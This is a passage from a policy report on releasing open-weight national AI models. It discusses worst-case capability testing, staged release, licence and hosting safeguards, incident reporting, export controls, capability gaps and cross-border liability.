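Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, it retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reports that the retrained model was less capable than its closed model o3, and that it might have been slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS.

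The comparison with other open models matters most because it estimates what a release would add to what is already available. The estimate depends on the testers' skill, and attackers will have years to improve on the testers' results with better tools, so a publisher should leave a margin for error.

#### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first offering a hosted version, then giving the weights to selected testers, and later publishing them. It can also release smaller models first. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two outside researchers had published their own copy of the largest version by August, so the staged release gave OpenAI less control than it had planned.

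Delaying the release of a model's weights is useful only if someone tests the model in the meantime. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The American and British institutes ran a limited set of cyber tests during those eleven days.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Let $q$ be that probability and $H$ the extra harm from publishing a dangerous model. If further testing would catch a share $s$ of dangerous models and take $m$ months, and each month of availability is worth $B$, waiting is better when

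$$s\,q\,H > m\,B$$

For a model well behind others that anyone can download, $H$ is close to zero, and a delay mainly hurts users. For a model near the frontier, $H$ could be very large, and a publisher that misjudges it can't withdraw the model. Nobody can reliably estimate all of these terms, but they give a reason to treat a 0.9-billion-parameter model differently from a 375-billion-parameter one.

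*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing how open a model is on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies publish capable models on a predictable schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect China to let companies publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country.

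### Safeguards after release

#### Licence terms

A licence can give a developer the right to sue people who break its terms, but it doesn't help the developer find them. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on the model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had little means of stopping it.

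Licence restrictions work better on hospitals, banks and hosting companies, which have lawyers and stand to lose something by breaking the terms. But K2 Horizon, A.X K2 and K-EXAONE 2.0 are released under Apache 2.0, which does not ban harmful uses.

#### Agreements with hosts

Hosting companies offer more control, because large models need large machines. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is roughly

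$$M = \frac{P\,b}{8}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits used to store each one. At four bits, a common compressed format, K-EXAONE 2.0 takes about 375 gigabytes and the largest K2 Horizon about 190. The new laptops that the Atlantic Council describes have up to 128 gigabytes, enough for a model with roughly 120 billion parameters. Most people who want the biggest national models will therefore use a host, which can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts.

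K2 Horizon's 32- and 36-billion-parameter models need only 16 to 18 gigabytes of memory when quantised to four bits, so people can easily run them without a hosting provider. A criminal group with enough money can buy or rent a server to run the larger models.

IFM could ask the main hosting companies to filter requests and report serious abuse. The companies could refuse and still serve the model under Apache 2.0, so IFM would have to offer something in return, such as technical support or early access to new versions. Download sites can also remove a model. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive forum posts, but people had already made copies.

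#### Reports and corrections

A publisher without usage logs has to rely on other people to report abuse. In software security, national computer emergency response teams already collect reports of flaws and warn users. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), China's team helped publish the country's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which responds to the spread of open-source models. Teams in South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland could take reports about national models. This would be better than leaving all reports to the university that made the model, which might be embarrassed by them. None of the programmes discussed here appears to publish an incident record, so there is little evidence of how well this would work.

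When the publisher learns of a flaw, it can release a notice and a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. Even users of hosted models can have trouble tracking down where they use those models. After the June suspension, the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools, alternative names and fallback settings that still pointed to the two models.

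Finding every derived copy of an open model is harder. If each maintainer passes on a warning with probability $p$, a user $k$ steps from the publisher receives it with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.7$, about 34 percent of users three steps away would receive it. IFM's 23 compressed builds help because they let more users get a model directly from the developer. IFM could also ask people who adapt its models to record the exact version they started from, so that a download site could warn the maintainers of every listed copy.

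The next table shows how the work could be divided when the publisher is public.

| Safeguard | What a university could do | What a ministry could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Filter its own pretraining data | Pay for the work and for expert advice | Does little against hacking |
| Test of a retrained version | Run the cyber tests and ask an institute to run the biological ones | Require both in the funding contract, with an outside tester | Attackers may do better later |
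| Staged release | Give testers access before the public | Hold back a payment until the tests are finished | Others may publish a similar model |
| Licence terms | Choose the terms and complain about breaches | Do the same, and enforce them in its own courts | Criminals ignore them |
| Hosting agreements | Negotiate with hosts | Make filters a condition of public contracts | No effect on private hardware |
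| Incident reporting | Keep a staffed contact address | Give the national response team the job | Depends on others to report |
| Correction notices | Publish the fix and notify known maintainers | Order public offices to update | Misses unlisted copies |

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open national models argue that a model used in public services should be open to inspection. Outsiders found the flaws in IFM's claims about the first K2 Think by examining its data and rerunning the model, which supports this argument. Supporters also want researchers and companies to be able to adapt models for languages that foreign developers neglect. Kaffee and Longpre note that widely shared open models influence which languages later applications support.

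The argument from access became much stronger in June 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed the reason was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The National Committee on United States-China Relations confirms that the government later removed the controls. But a Lawfare commentary says the lost trust will be hard to repair, and notes that the Japanese company Sakana now advertises a model as free of export-control risk. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts blame improvised decisions about access for weakening Washington's effort to sell American AI abroad.

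*Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, argues that open weights end the dependence that lets one government switch off another country's AI capability overnight. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that only an open-weight model can really belong to an individual user, while a company can restrict or withdraw a closed one.

The suspension is a good reason for a government to hold a copy of a capable model. It is a weaker reason to train one, because a ministry that had downloaded China's GLM-5.2 would have been just as safe from the American order. It is an even weaker reason to publish one, since a government can share private weights with its own offices. Publication mostly protects other countries, and it lets outsiders check the model.

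The case for training a model is that foreign developers may stop releasing new ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warns that many national projects will need a different base model if Meta keeps its next frontier models closed. China may also become a less dependable source. On 16 October 2026, its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, says the draft could signal a shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open-weight models.

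The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* describes the criteria more broadly, saying that meeting any one of several thresholds is enough. Either way, open models would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain is exempt. Exporters must already register transfers, even though the rules are not yet final, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

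The draft matters even to a programme with its own base model. Kimi K3, which generated many of K2 Horizon's training examples, has 2.8 trillion parameters. IFM can keep using the copy it has, but Moonshot might need a licence to export the next version, and Beijing could later make those licences harder to get.

Opponents of unrestricted release stress that a mistake cannot be undone. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements about them may be wrong, and that an open model that clears a badly set threshold spreads worldwide.

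They also doubt that small public teams have enough safety staff to make such a decision. The K2 Team's lack of weapons tests and of tests after retraining could reflect a staff shortage or the team's priorities. No programme discussed here appears to publish how many people work on safety, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a team is short of staff.

The fear of a race among states has some support too. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "rare, historic opportunity". US Representative Ro Khanna said his country had to lead in open-source AI or risk letting China become the world's AI producer (Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. The evidence for a race to publish national models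 is weaker. CNAS counted 41 new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, but 80 percent were for infrastructure.

Most people in this dispute don't want a complete ban. Anthropic says it has never advocated one and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater risk than open models. Commercial interests are also involved. Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia gains from many small developers needing chips, while the chip controls and mandatory tests that Anthropic prefers would favour companies that already have computing power.

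### Are national models too far behind to matter?

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Rogin and Frankel report that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points below the leading closed American model. The best closed score had risen to 63 by the time of the Korean contest results in August. Outside tests put the lag at roughly three to eight months, depending on the model and subject, and the British institute found that the lag had shrunk in hacking. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had suggested that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap instead.

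National models score much lower. The comparison below assumes that the sources used the same version of the index in July and August 2026. The SK Telecom and Upstage scores are calculated from their contest points.

| Model | Score | Points behind Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, August | 63 | 6 ahead |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 6 |
| Motif, dropped from the Korean contest | 47 | 10 |
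| Upstage | 38 | 19 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 26 |

The three remaining Korean teams' models trailed Kimi K3, the best open model, by about three to four times as much as K3 trailed the best closed model. For misuse, the gap to K3 matters more than the gap to the closed model, because attackers can also download K3. Based on these scores, publishing the Korean models added very little to what attackers could already do.

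The risk from releasing K2 Horizon is harder to dismiss, at least for a particular kind of attack, because IFM's largest model ranks near the top of its comparisons with other open models on coding and agent tests. The risk from Korea's planned frontier model would also be harder to dismiss, because Vice Minister Ryu wants it to match China's best models.

The argument also assumes that stronger open models will keep appearing. If Beijing used its new controls to stop their release, national models would gradually catch up with the best ones already available. Kimi K3 would remain downloadable, so a national model would have to pass K3's level before its release gave attackers much that they didn't already have. Its publisher could then no longer point to a stronger model that was already public.

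Being behind reduces only the risk of misuse by attackers. It doesn't protect the public from a weak model's mistakes in a government office.

### Who answers for harm across borders?

In practice, the company or public office that used the model is the easiest to hold responsible. Suppose a Dutch company adapts K2 Horizon for medical advice, a German hospital uses the product on an American cloud service, and a patient is harmed. The patient can sue in Germany, where the hospital has assets and the Dutch company sells its product. Suing IFM in Abu Dhabi would be much harder, and the patient would have to show that the fault was in the original weights and not in the Dutch company's changes.

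The EU's new product liability law applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for the software's defects. The law therefore also gives the Dutch company a strong reason to test K2 Horizon itself, whatever IFM has published.

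IFM's model card for K2 Think V2 makes users "solely responsible", and Apache 2.0 disclaims most liability. A licence can allocate liability between the publisher and its users, but a patient harmed by the model never agreed to it. A ministry that publishes a model may have a better defence in state immunity, which generally prevents one country's courts from judging another's government. Many countries make an exception for commercial activity, but whether giving away a language model counts as commercial appears to be untested.

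Deliberate misuse is worse for victims because the attacker responsible may be impossible to find, and there may be no intermediary company to sue. Cheung and Wang also note that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights that are already public.

States have accepted responsibility for privately built technology before. A 1972 convention requires a country that launches a space object to pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if a private company owns it. Canada claimed compensation after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over its territory in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

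That rule would be hard to apply to model weights. Investigators can trace a satellite to its launch, but an attack may leave no sign of which model the attacker used, and the attacker may have retrained it first. Governments could more realistically agree on duties to cooperate. Each sponsor would name an office to answer foreign reports, share its safety tests with the affected country, and warn users when it confirms a flaw. A ministry could accept these duties for its own programme without waiting for a treaty.
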